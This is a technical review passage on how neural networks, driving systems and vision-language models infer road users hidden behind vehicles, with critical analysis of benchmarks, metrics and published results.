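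### Whether objects must be built in

Melanie Mitchell's view that machines need the right innate knowledge is similar to the core knowledge hypothesis in psychology, according to which people represent objects using systems that are innate or develop very early. ADEPT follows this hypothesis. PLATO's better results with object-based representations support the weaker claim that dividing a scene into objects makes physics easier to learn.

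V-JEPA is the best evidence that neural networks can learn object permanence from video. On IntPhys video pairs where the impossible event happened behind an occluder, it made errors on 0.6% of permanence tests and 0.2% of continuity tests. An earlier method that relied on object outlines made errors on 19% and 47%, respectively. When trained on only 128 hours of distinct video, replayed many times, V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

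That conclusion is too strong if "understanding" has to carry over to unfamiliar scenes. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. They suspect that networks also need data about their own movements and actions. However, Xu and Cai calculate that this network processed only about 467,000 clips in training, compared with 276 million for a large V-JEPA. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials had far more training and still scored only 54% in Su and colleagues' test, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough.

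None of the eight models Bordes and colleagues tested on IntPhys 2 had built-in objects, so their poor scores don't show that objects must be built in. A model that does have them, such as ADEPT, might do no better if its recogniser failed on realistic scenes. Xie and Alanwar's experiments also suggest that the training method matters at least as much as the lack of built-in objects. After 16,000 more training steps on natural video, a V-JEPA 2 predictor kept track of a moving hidden ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, although it still tended to lose a stationary one. With a different way of hiding parts of the training video, the network instead predicted that a moving ball would stay where it was last seen. A network with that habit would predict that the cyclist was still behind the van after she had ridden out the other side.

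Neural networks can therefore learn object permanence, but so far it is short-lived and depends heavily on the details of training. A program with built-in objects, like the one by Suchan and colleagues, can keep track of a hidden cyclist for as long as its rules specify. A fairer comparison would run both kinds of system on the same realistic videos. Xie and Alanwar say they would first add a model with built-in memory to their own test.

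## Finding hidden road users in recorded traffic

Networks can learn from recorded traffic to keep track of road users who have gone out of sight, but only if training includes them. Standard practice is to leave them out. Networks can also estimate where someone they have never detected might be, though much less accurately. Some of the best evidence for those estimates comes from how other drivers behave.

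### Why standard scoring discourages memory

nuScenes, a dataset that many driving researchers use, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars, and the dataset gives the positions of road users twice a second. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, the scoring leaves out any object with no lidar or radar return. Waymo's open dataset has a similar rule. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), even its harder difficulty level covers only objects with at least one lidar point.

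If a network correctly predicts the position of a cyclist hidden behind a van, the prediction counts as a false alarm because the scoring does not include her.

The usual score is average precision. Researchers rank a network's predictions from most to least confident and work down the list. At each correct prediction, they record the precision, which is the share of predictions so far that were correct. They average these values over all the road users in the data, counting zero for each one the network missed. Suppose there are four visible cyclists, and the network's five predictions are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.42. If the second prediction correctly located a hidden cyclist, it would still count as wrong, and the network would have scored higher, 0.50, without it.

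In the nuScenes dataset, a prediction is correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre. Researchers calculate average precision for each of ten object classes at distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the mean of the results is the mean average precision (mAP). *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, also excludes any part of the calculation where the precision or the share of objects found is below 10%. A network can therefore score 0 even if it finds some of the objects.

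### Training a network to remember

Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, changed both the labels and the network. They calculated that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are unobservable at any given moment, meaning that they return no lidar or radar signal. To train and test networks on them, the researchers built an extended set of labels called nuScenes-Permanence:

| Source of the label | Number of labels |
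|---|---|
| Standard nuScenes labels | 932,000 |
| nuScenes labels that the standard scoring drops | 266,000 |
| Positions interpolated between two sightings | 11,000 |
| Positions extrapolated after the last sighting | 119,000 |
| Total | 1.33 million |

Papais and colleagues call this a 30% increase, but it is about 43%. The added labels make up 30% of the new total.

About a third of the added labels are estimates, and most of those are for road users who did not reappear before the recording ended. To check the estimates, the researchers applied the same procedure to stretches where they knew the true position. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. To allow for this, they accept larger errors in the scoring the longer a road user has been out of sight. If a pedestrian was walking steadily at 1.4 m/s when she disappeared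 two seconds ago, this adds about 0.9 metres to the usual limits.

The network, also called BeyondSight, extends SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving system that uses only cameras. SparseDrive keeps an internal list of road users, which its later parts use to predict movement and plan a path. BeyondSight updates this list in three stages:

1. It moves each road user from the previous moment forward to a predicted current position, without using the new camera images.
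2. It corrects this list using the new images and adds anyone who has just appeared.
3. It merges the two versions, keeps the more confident entry for each road user and refines the result.

When a van hides a cyclist, the second stage has no evidence of her in the images, but the merged results can still include her entry from the first stage. The researchers train the second stage only on observable road users, so training doesn't reward it for reporting people who don't appear in the images. They train the other two stages on all road users, including hidden ones.

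| Training labels | Network | mAP for unobservable road users | Average planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SparseDrive | 0 | 0.61 m |
| Standard | SparseDrive with the first stage added | 0 | 0.60 m |
| Extended | SparseDrive | 0.021 | 0.61 m |
| Extended | SparseDrive with the first stage added | 0.126 | 0.58 m |
| Extended | BeyondSight | 0.249 | 0.54 m |

Carrying road users forward didn't help when the training labels left out the hidden ones. Extending the labels without carrying road users forward helped only slightly. Combining the two changes produced the gain without worsening results for observable road users, for whom BeyondSight scored 0.421 and SparseDrive 0.415.

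SparseDrive must have found some hidden road users despite its original score of 0, because Papais and colleagues also report how accurately it predicted those road users' paths. It either found too few or produced too many false alarms to score above 0. A distant pedestrian may return no lidar signal and still be visible to a camera, so part of BeyondSight's score could come from detecting visible road users rather than remembering hidden ones. That part is probably small, because SparseDrive uses the same cameras and scored only 0.021 after training on the same labels.

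A score of 0.249 is still low. BeyondSight kept track of 62% of road users who had been unobservable for up to two seconds, 53% of those unobservable for two to four seconds and 35% of those unobservable for four to six seconds. In the first group, 85% of its predictions of hidden road users were false, and in the last group 98% were. Many of these false predictions probably had low confidence, since the average precision would otherwise be lower. But if a planner gave all predictions equal weight, it would mostly be avoiding road users who weren't there.

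The method also covers only road users the network has already detected, and it works best if they keep moving much as they did before they were hidden. Papais and colleagues exclude sudden hidden manoeuvres from their benchmark, so it doesn't test cases such as a cyclist braking hard behind the van.

### Whether remembering improved the plans

The planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. It fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres, although the researchers left the planning part of the network unchanged. But the test was open-loop, and a planned path 7 centimetres closer to the recorded one is weak evidence of safer driving.

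Papais and colleagues also selected 600 moments when a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path in the next four seconds. At these moments, the planning error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08.

The paper doesn't give a unit for these two rates, but they must be percentages. If 0.163 meant 16.3%, SparseDrive would have had almost 100 collisions in these 600 moments, but its rate of 0.08% on the whole test set amounts to only about five collisions in about 6,000 moments. So the collision rate fell from about one in 600 moments to about half that, averaged over plans of one, two and three seconds. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

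### Predicting people who were never in view

*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) calls an occlusion short-term if the sensors detected the hidden person a moment ago, and long-term if they have not detected her in recent observations.

Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, trained a network called MatchInformer to infer where hidden road users are and predict how they will move. Using recorded traffic from Waymo, they drew straight lines outwards from the recording car to find the areas hidden from it, then left the road users in those areas out of the network's input. MatchInformer receives a road map and one second of movement by the visible road users. It places a grid of points 1.5 metres apart over the hidden areas and estimates the probability that each point represents a car, a bicycle, a pedestrian or nothing. It also predicts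 several paths a road user at each point might take over the next four seconds.

Most of these points are empty, so a network could do well in training by predicting that all of them are empty. SceneInformer, an earlier network of this kind, counteracted this by giving occupied points 50 times as much weight. As a result, it marked whole clusters of points around each likely position. At the settings used for its published results, fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied actually were.

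Rothenhäusler and colleagues reduced this duplication by pairing each real road user with exactly one prediction during training. The cost of a pair is

cost = *λ*₁ × distance between them − *λ*₂ × predicted probability of the correct class

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are chosen weights. Training uses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, a procedure called Hungarian matching. A prediction one metre away from a real car can then count as correct with a small penalty, while extra predictions around the same car count as errors.

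To score the result, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN are the numbers of points correctly marked as occupied and as empty, and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly marked as occupied and as empty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 points are occupied and a network marks 100 points as occupied, including all 10. The other 90 are false positives, and the network's MCC is 0.30.

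When predictions could be up to 2 metres off, MatchInformer scored between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on how much of the scene was hidden. SceneInformer scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

These scores cover both hidden road users that had been in view earlier and ones that had not. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate two scenes, each with one hidden car that had been in view and one that had not. Both networks marked the area around the previously visible car in both scenes. In one scene they completely missed the car that had not been in view, and in the other they gave some probability to its position. Two scenes are not much evidence, but the combined scores may well overstate how good the networks are at finding road users they have never detected.

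### What the predictions do for a planner

An earlier study found that predictions about hidden road users would seldom change a planner's path. Christianos, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models*, trained one network to predict which hidden areas were occupied and a second to generate paths that road users might take out of those areas. A planner then considered up to 1,000 of these paths when choosing its own. In 98% of the nuScenes test scenes, a planner that knew the position of every hidden road user chose the same path as one that ignored them all.

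Christianos and colleagues then calculated the cost of each planner's choices, using the true positions of the hidden road users. The cost covered collision risk, progress and smoothness, among other things. The table shows how much higher it was than for the planner that knew everything:

| Planner | All scenes | Scenes where hidden road users affected the best path |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 0.3% | 8.0% |
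| Uses the predicted paths | 8.9% | 6.0% |

The predictions improved the plans in scenes where hidden road users mattered but made them worse overall. The extra caution may still have been justified, because nuScenes contains less than six hours of driving and is unlikely to include the rare collisions that caution is meant to prevent.

Recordings can also omit hidden road users that the recording car never detected. Christianos and colleagues suggest this is why, in a closed-loop replay, the planner with predictions did slightly better than the one that was supposed to have complete information. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it could only hide road users who were already in the recording, so a child who stood behind a van throughout would be missing from the reference answers.

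Newer work is moving away from predicting the exact paths of hidden road users. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes predicting these paths precisely as a significant challenge and predicts a map of risk instead. It aims to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case planners by learning from real traffic.

### Using other drivers as sensors

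Suppose the car in the next lane stops at a crossing for no visible reason. It blocks the view of the crossing, but its driver can see whether anyone is there. Suppose also, with invented figures, that someone is crossing 2% of the time. The other car's behaviour changes this probability according to the odds formula given earlier:

| What the other car does | How likely this is if someone is crossing | How likely this is if nobody is | Probability that someone is crossing |
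|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Keeps going | 10% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Stops after signalling a turn | 90% | 50% | 3.5% |

In the last row, the car has already signalled. Stopping is then much weaker evidence of a pedestrian, because the driver may be waiting to turn.

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, estimated such probabilities from data. Five people drove towards a crossing in a simulator 1,440 times in all, and in half of these trials a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The researchers sorted the drivers' movements into ten typical patterns and counted how often each occurred when a given patch of road was occupied or empty. A simulated car had its view blocked by the driver's car and used Bayes' rule to fill in the hidden part of its map. This improved the map's average score from 1.085 to 0.169, where 0 is a perfect map.

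The method worked less consistently on real recordings from a car's camera. For these, Afolabi and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian was present and predicted only the pedestrian's position. Spreading the probability evenly over the hidden area gave the true position a probability of 0.064. The method raised this to 0.257 when the car had stopped and 0.080 when it was slowing down, but lowered it to 0.002 when the car was moving fast. The researchers attribute the poor result to steady driving revealing little about what is ahead and to their data containing few examples of it.

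*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) addresses this ambiguity with a neural network. The network takes one second of a driver's movement and produces up to 100 possible maps of the road ahead of that driver, each with a probability. For a driver moving at a steady speed, one likely map shows an open road and another shows traffic. The system then combines the maps from all visible drivers. In one example, four drivers had stopped to let a hidden car pass, and the combined map correctly showed that the hidden area was occupied.

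They tested it on overhead recordings of a real junction, which show vehicles that would be hidden from a driver on the road. The system classified 72.2% of the hidden map squares correctly, compared with 68.2% for a version of Afolabi and colleagues' method. But it recognised only 66.0% of the occupied squares, while the older method recognised 83.4%. Overall accuracy barely reflects this weakness because, judging from the scores, only about 1% of the squares were occupied. A program that called every hidden square empty would have been about 99% accurate without finding any of the occupied ones.

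Neither method accounts for what the other driver intends to do. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that does, without using a neural network. It calculates how well the other car's movements fit each combination of a possible destination and a possible hidden road user. If a car slows near a junction, the program allows for both the possibility that it is turning and the possibility that someone is crossing.

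In three simulated scenes where the hidden road user could eventually come into view, a planner that used these probabilities avoided every collision. A planner that used only the most likely explanation did not, because it left out dangers that were less likely but serious.

### Expectation in familiar streets

Itkina and colleagues trained and tested their network at the same junction, using different vehicles for each. A network can do well on such a test by learning which lanes are usually busy. For one driver moving at a steady speed, their network favoured the map with traffic ahead, which the researchers suggest may reflect the usual traffic there. Such an expectation is useful to a planner, but it may not carry over to a different junction.

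MatchInformer's errors also suggest that it has learned only a limited amount about roads. In one scene, the car was in a car park and a parked vehicle partly blocked its view of the road. MatchInformer predicted that any hidden cars in the far lane would face the same way as those in the near lane. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found this error particularly noticeable when no oncoming car was visible. A driver would know which way the traffic should be going even then.

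Most of these predictions would not change if a ball rolled out from behind a van. MatchInformer and the methods of Afolabi, Itkina and their colleagues use the movements of road users, along with a road map in MatchInformer's case, so they have no information about the ball. BeyondSight receives camera images, but it is trained to keep track of road users it has already detected.

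## Asking vision-language models about hidden hazards

Vision-language models (VLMs) are the neural networks most likely to predict that a child will follow a ball into the road, because they learn from text and people have often written about that danger. In tests with road scenes, VLMs tend to be better at recommending caution than at identifying the hidden hazard. Few of these tests can distinguish a VLM that uses a clue such as the ball from one that would recommend caution on any street.

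### What reading can supply

Material for learner drivers describes unusual situations that rarely appear in driving datasets. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) make this point about official knowledge tests in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*. But a VLM that has read that children chase balls still has to apply that fact to a particular street, and the novice drivers beside the parked truck seemed to fail at this step.

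VLMs have some usable knowledge of where unseen things are likely to be. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two of them, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to point to the places they would check when searching a photograph for an object such as a bottle. The object was absent from 2,413 of the photographs, so the models had to pick places where it might plausibly be. Zhang compared these places with where people looked during the same search, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Qwen scored 0.45 and Gemma 0.40, while a network trained on people's eye movements scored 0.54. Qwen and Gemma scored only about 0.2 against people who were memorising the same photographs, so they weren't just picking eye-catching spots.

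This resembles looking at the front edge of a parked truck, but the driver's task is harder because Zhang's prompt named the object to search for, while a driver has to look for a child without being told to. The test used still images from a set that excluded photographs containing people or animals. The order in which the models listed places matched the order in which people looked barely better than chance. Zhang writes that any use in driving would need validation on moving images. *Comparing human gaze and vision language model attention* reports that GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude also pick out regions broadly similar to those people look at in safety-relevant scenes. However, a model can point to the right place without identifying what might come out of it.

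### Identifying the hazard from a clue

In *What's Hidden Matters*, Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models about hidden road users in nuScenes recordings. They selected 1,250 two-second windows in which knowing about a mostly hidden road user would have changed a planner's path the most. Each answer had seven scored parts, including the type of road user, what was hiding it and its direction. Without extra training, the best model averaged 44%. After training on 1,000 of the windows, the best model averaged 59% on the other 250.

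These averages include some easy points. Before training, the smallest model named the type of road user correctly 64% of the time while scoring zero on the other six parts, which suggests that guessing a common type is often enough to get that part right. A road user also counted as hidden even if up to 40% of it was visible, so some answers required only recognising part of a car. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers after the researchers told it what was there.

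*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* comes closer to the ball, because its clips contain a clue but end before the hazard becomes visible. Its dataset has 523 driving scenarios, each with an expert summary of how the clue relates to the hazard. In one, a car ahead brakes on a motorway, and the expected inference is that something is blocking the road beyond it. Another VLM, Qwen-VL-max, compares each answer with the experts' explanation and grades it from 0 to 3 on several criteria, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1:

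- Risk recognition measures whether the answer names the right hazard and explains how the clue points to it.
- The false-risk score measures whether the scene supports the hazards named. A higher score means fewer unsupported claims.
- The action score measures whether the suggested response is safe, efficient and specific enough for a driving system to carry out.

The researchers trained seven models on general driving questions and then on these scenarios. Three of them show the range of results:

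| Model | Risk recognition, before and after | False-risk score, before and after | Action score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.26, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.33, 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.27, 0.45 | 0.09, 0.16 | 0.27, 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.04, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.81 |

Training improved the suggested actions far more than the recognition of hazards. The test set had only about 78 scenarios, so small gains in recognition, such as Qwen's, could be due to chance. The gains in suggested actions are too large to be due to chance, but a model could make them without getting better at inferring hazards. Every scenario contains a real hazard, so a model can improve by learning that slowing down is usually right, and part of the score is for giving commands in a usable form. Even the best false-risk score, 0.26, means that the judge found most hazard claims poorly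 supported.

Training Qwen on separate reasoning steps as well as complete answers helped it avoid unsupported claims. Its false-risk score rose from 0.10 to 0.26, but recognition was almost unchanged.

The researchers also compared Qwen before and after training in three kinds of blind spot. To have enough examples, they used all 523 scenarios, including those from training:

| Kind of blind spot | Scenarios | Risk recognition, before and after | False-risk score, before and after |
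|---|---|---|---|
| General | 153 | 0.27, 0.45 | 0.07, 0.20 |
| At a crossing or junction | 55 | 0.41, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Another road user unexpectedly gives way | 37 | 0.25, 0.32 | 0.08, 0.05 |

At crossings and junctions, the model made slightly fewer unsupported claims but recognised fewer of the real hazards. When the researchers inspected the errors, they found that the model often misjudged how its own car was approaching the junction, especially at higher speeds. Greater reluctance to name hazards would produce the same pattern of scores, but it probably isn't the main explanation, because the false-risk score improved by only three grading points out of a possible 165, while recognition fell by 19.

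The trained Qwen model was also too slow to give its full answer before the hazard appeared in a typical clip. The hazard typically became visible 1.63 seconds after the clue, but the model took 2.35 seconds to answer on a data-centre processor. A smaller model took 1.49 seconds.

The model's internal representations may be useful even without its written answer. When the researchers fed them to a small planner, the planner's score rose from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100 on a general open-loop test, though that test does not isolate hidden hazards.

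### Dangers that have not yet developed

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three open VLMs on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh. The images show rickshaws, roadside markets, people crossing informally and buses that block the view. Each model had to say whether there was a major hazard, choose its type from a list, judge its timing and severity, and select defensive actions. A hazard was "immediate" if it was already a threat and "latent" if it might become one. Latent hazards include visible people who might step into the road as well as hidden pedestrians.

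Answers about type, timing and severity had to match the label exactly. For actions, the researchers divided the number of actions in both the label and the model's answer by the number in either. If the label is "slow down, watch the hidden area, keep distance" and the model answers "slow down, prepare to brake", one of the four different actions is in both, so the score is 25%.

| Model | Type of hazard | Timing | Severity | Overlap in actions |
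|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.2% | 9.2% | 58.8% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.0% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 25.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 27.6% | 1.6% | 49.8% | 29.9% |
| Always "rickshaw" and "latent" | 41.0% | 80.8% | – | – |

The fixed answers in the last row scored higher than every model. All three models scored between 88.0% and 89.2% on whether a major hazard was present, about the same as the 89.0% they would have scored by always answering yes.

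Al Maruf and colleagues do not report separate timing scores for latent and immediate hazards, but their totals limit what those scores could be. MiniCPM never answered "latent", so it got all 404 latent cases wrong. Its eight correct answers must all have come from the 41 immediate cases, so it got about 20% of those right. Even if every correct timing answer from InternVL and Qwen was for a latent hazard, InternVL got no more than 15% of the latent cases right and Qwen no more than 11%.

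These timing scores probably make the models' errors look more dangerous than they are. MiniCPM answered "both" for 283 images, although no image had that label, and a driver who treats a possible danger as immediate will slow too early rather than too late. A still image also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The severity results are more worrying, because InternVL had the highest overall accuracy but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases. The models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, but struggled to choose specific responses such as watching a hidden area.

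The benchmark also includes two kinds of "reasoning trap". In 65% of the images, the labellers thought the scene might lead a model to report things that weren't there. In 57%, they thought it might lead a model to assume features of Western roads, such as zebra crossings. Each model had to flag these scenes, and none flagged more than 2% of either kind. The prompt had told the models not to invent road features, and a model that followed this instruction might reasonably report no problem, so the low rates don't show that the models made these errors. To measure how often they invented things, people would have to check their written answers.

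Four undergraduates labelled 125 images each, and two of them then reviewed the whole set, including their own work. Nobody measured how often independent labellers would agree, so it is unclear what score a careful human driver would get.

### Small changes in wording or image

How well a VLM appears to notice a blocked view can depend heavily on the prompt. Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to judge visibility at junctions in dashcam images, using human judgements as the reference. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its recall, the share of relevant cases it found, from 21.7% to 57.0%.

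Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *NuRisk*, asked VLMs to rate the risk from each road user on a six-point scale, based on distance and time to collision. Explaining the task and the safety measures in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15% to 33% correct but lowered GPT-5 Mini from 30% to 25%. A smaller model trained for the task reached 41%. When the researchers also gave Gemini positions, speeds and accelerations as text, it reached 92%, so its main weakness seems to be extracting distance and motion from images. Gao and colleagues used overhead drawings to avoid occlusion, so this result gives little direct evidence about hidden hazards, though it fits the misjudged approaches to junctions in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*.

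Damage to the image matters too. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a phrase. The hazard score for an image *x* was

Λ(*x*) = best match with a hazard phrase − best match with a safe phrase

A positive score counted as a hazard. The hazard phrases included "a cyclist in the lane", and the safe phrases included "a clear lane ahead". Richards altered 2,000 road images in seven ways, including blur, fog and low light, and the classification changed 14.4% of the time on average. Motion blur changed 24.2% of classifications, mostly from hazard to safe.

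Covering part of the image changed 17.8% of CLIP's verdicts, mostly from safe to hazard. This is weak evidence of caution about hidden areas, because the covered patch could have been anywhere in the image and none of the phrases described a hidden person. CLIP matches images to phrases rather than answering questions, so a full VLM might give more stable verdicts.

### Rewards for warning about everything

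A model that answers "a child may emerge" for every street is nearly always right, since a child might emerge from almost anywhere, but a planner can't use that answer to decide where to slow down more. The table compares this model with one that never warns and with a hypothetical model that uses clues imperfectly. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes in which a model warns.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if 90% of scenes are hazardous | Accuracy if 1% are hazardous |
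|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Never warns | 0% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Uses clues | 70% | 10% | 72% | 90% |

The model that always warns has the highest recall, and also the highest accuracy when most scenes are hazardous. When hazards are as rare as on real roads, the model that never warns has the highest accuracy. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is 0 for both of these models and 60 percentage points for the useful one, so only this difference identifies the useful model in both cases.

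Most of the tests above lack the harmless scenes needed to make it. Chahe and colleagues included none, and neither did *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*. Its false-risk score penalises invented hazards, but only in scenes that also contain a real one. Al Maruf and colleagues included 55 images without a major hazard, which is enough for a rough false-alarm rate, but they report only overall accuracy. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, used a better mix for a hazard alarm based on CLIP. Their hazard clips contained few uneventful moments, so they added ordinary driving until about half of the roughly 68,000 frames were harmless.

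A model can also do well on an unbalanced test without using the images. When Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) removed all visual information from a set of driving questions in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, a VLM still answered over 90% of the perception questions correctly.

Another problem is that prompts that mention danger imply that there is something to find. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, asking the untrained Qwen model to identify a clue first, rather than asking directly for the risk, raised its risk recognition only from 0.34 to 0.36, while its false-risk score worsened, falling from 0.18 to 0.04. Asking for a clue seems to have led the model to supply one even when the scene contained none, although the same change made no difference to the false-risk score of an InternVL model. Drivers get no such prompt, so it would be fairer to ask the model how fast to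 go.

A VLM may also have memorised a familiar example such as the ball. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* found a related error in some low-scoring answers, where the trained model matched the wrong clue to a familiar kind of danger. The dog lead suggested earlier would be a better test, with a piece of rope lying on the road as its paired control.

### People and models on the same questions

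Few comparisons between people and VLMs isolate hidden hazards. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) asked people and VLMs the same questions about sequences of driving images. The best of more than 25 VLMs answered 57% correctly. People answered 56% correctly when they saw the frames side by side, as the VLMs did, and 65% when they saw them as an animation. Only eight people took part, and the questions were about things such as speed, turning and traffic lights rather than hazards.

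*Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (Driessen, Dodou and colleagues) compared risk ratings from GPT-4V, an older VLM, with people's ratings of 210 still images, each rated by about 650 people. This measures agreement with people's impressions of risk, and people may overlook hidden hazards.

There appears to be no published test of the strongest VLMs of 2026 on hidden road hazards. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on a puzzle in which blocks hide one another. Gemini solved 3% of a set of problems chosen because they were hard for it. When it only had to report what each view showed, and separate programs combined the views and planned the moves, the success rate rose to 84%. Combining partial views therefore seems to have been a major weakness. The puzzle does not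 require a model to estimate whether someone might be behind a van, because the other views show what one view hides.

Crundall's "what happens next?" test could fill this gap if both people and VLMs took it. The test would need harmless clips as well as hazardous ones, and researchers would have to film new clips because a VLM may have been trained on the published ones.

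## Whether driving networks slow before a hidden pedestrian appears

Driving networks can learn to slow beside a parked vehicle before anyone steps out from behind it, if the driving they copy includes this behavior. In the test most like the parked-van example, extra training raised the share of plans that slowed in time from 10% to 58% for one vision-language-action model (VLA) and from 30% to 63% for another. These networks may have learned to expect a hidden person, or they may have learned only to slow beside parked vehicles.

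### Adding pedestrians to recorded streets

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few people stepping out from behind vehicles, so Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made their own examples in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt 140 scenes from nuScenes as three-dimensional models and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions of each network, and 20 for the final test. They turned the 20 test scenes into 200 events, 160 with adults and 40 with children. Each event had a control with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

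A program, the expert, demonstrated how to drive:

1. It slows the car to 4 m/s (9 mph) before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone is behind it.
2. If a pedestrian appears, it keeps this speed for a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes to stop 1 metre short of her.
3. It drives on once she is clear. If nobody appears, it passes at 4 m/s and then speeds up.

The expert doesn't respond to the pedestrian before she is visible, so it avoids the main fault of privileged experts.

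When the pedestrian appears, a car travelling at 4 m/s has a time to collision, *d*, of between 1.10 and 2.00 seconds. It covers 2 metres during the reaction time and must leave 1 metre at the end, so the deceleration it needs is

*a* = 4² / [2(4*d* − 2 − 1)] = 8 / (4*d* − 3)

The required deceleration ranges from 5.7 m/s² for the shortest times to 1.6 m/s² for the longest. A car can brake at these rates on a dry road. The closest pedestrians appear only 4.4 metres ahead, and a car still travelling at 8 m/s would cover 4 of those metres before it began to brake.

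Luo and colleagues gave extra training to two VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, and to LAW, a driving network without a language model. After each of five rounds, they measured how often each network failed at each level of difficulty, then generated more training scenes at the levels where it failed most. About 80% of the training examples were ordinary nuScenes driving, to keep the networks from getting worse at it.

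### More slowing, but little extra braking

The first test was open-loop. The expert drove, and at set moments the researchers asked each network for a plan. They scored several things separately:

- The collision-free rate is the share of plans that don't hit the pedestrian, from half a second before she appears until the expert has nearly finished braking.
- Anticipatory slowing is the share of plans that bring the car down to 4.5 m/s or less in time. The networks make these plans when the expert starts to slow and again when it is halfway through.
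- Reactive braking is the share of pairs in which the plan at the moment the pedestrian appears is more than 1 metre shorter than the plan in the paired control.
- Control progress is the distance planned in the paired controls, as a share of the expert's distance.

| Network | Collision-free rate, before and after | Anticipatory slowing, before and after | Reactive braking, before and after | Control progress, before and after |
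|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1%, 57.9% | 10.0%, 57.5% | 9.0%, 11.5% | 75.1%, 91.4% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0%, 76.5% | 29.7%, 63.1% | 4.5%, 18.5% | 88.4%, 73.3% |
| LAW | 96.7%, 79.1% | 100%, 87.2% | 3.5%, 55.0% | 11.3%, 87.2% |

The gains in the two VLAs' collision-free rates are too large to be due to the choice of test scenes. But the VLAs learned the first part of the demonstration, slowing in advance, much better than the second, responding to a visible pedestrian. Even after training, AutoVLA planned a clearly shorter path for a visible pedestrian in only about one pair in nine.

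The reactive-braking score probably understates what ReCogDrive can do, because it is based on the first image in which any of three cameras shows the pedestrian, and ReCogDrive uses only one of those cameras. In later recordings from a test track, the researchers scored several moments after a dummy pedestrian appeared. ReCogDrive reacted about half the time, scoring 51% before the extra training and 49% after it.

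The anticipatory-slowing score may be somewhat generous. Half of the plans start when the expert is already slowing, and both VLAs receive information about the car's recent motion, so a network with the copycat problem described earlier could do well on those plans by continuing to slow. If each event supplied one plan of each kind, and every plan that started with the expert already slowing passed, AutoVLA could have reached its score with only 15% of its plans at the start of slowing passing, and ReCogDrive with only 26%. But the networks had the same help before training, so it can't by itself explain the improvement.

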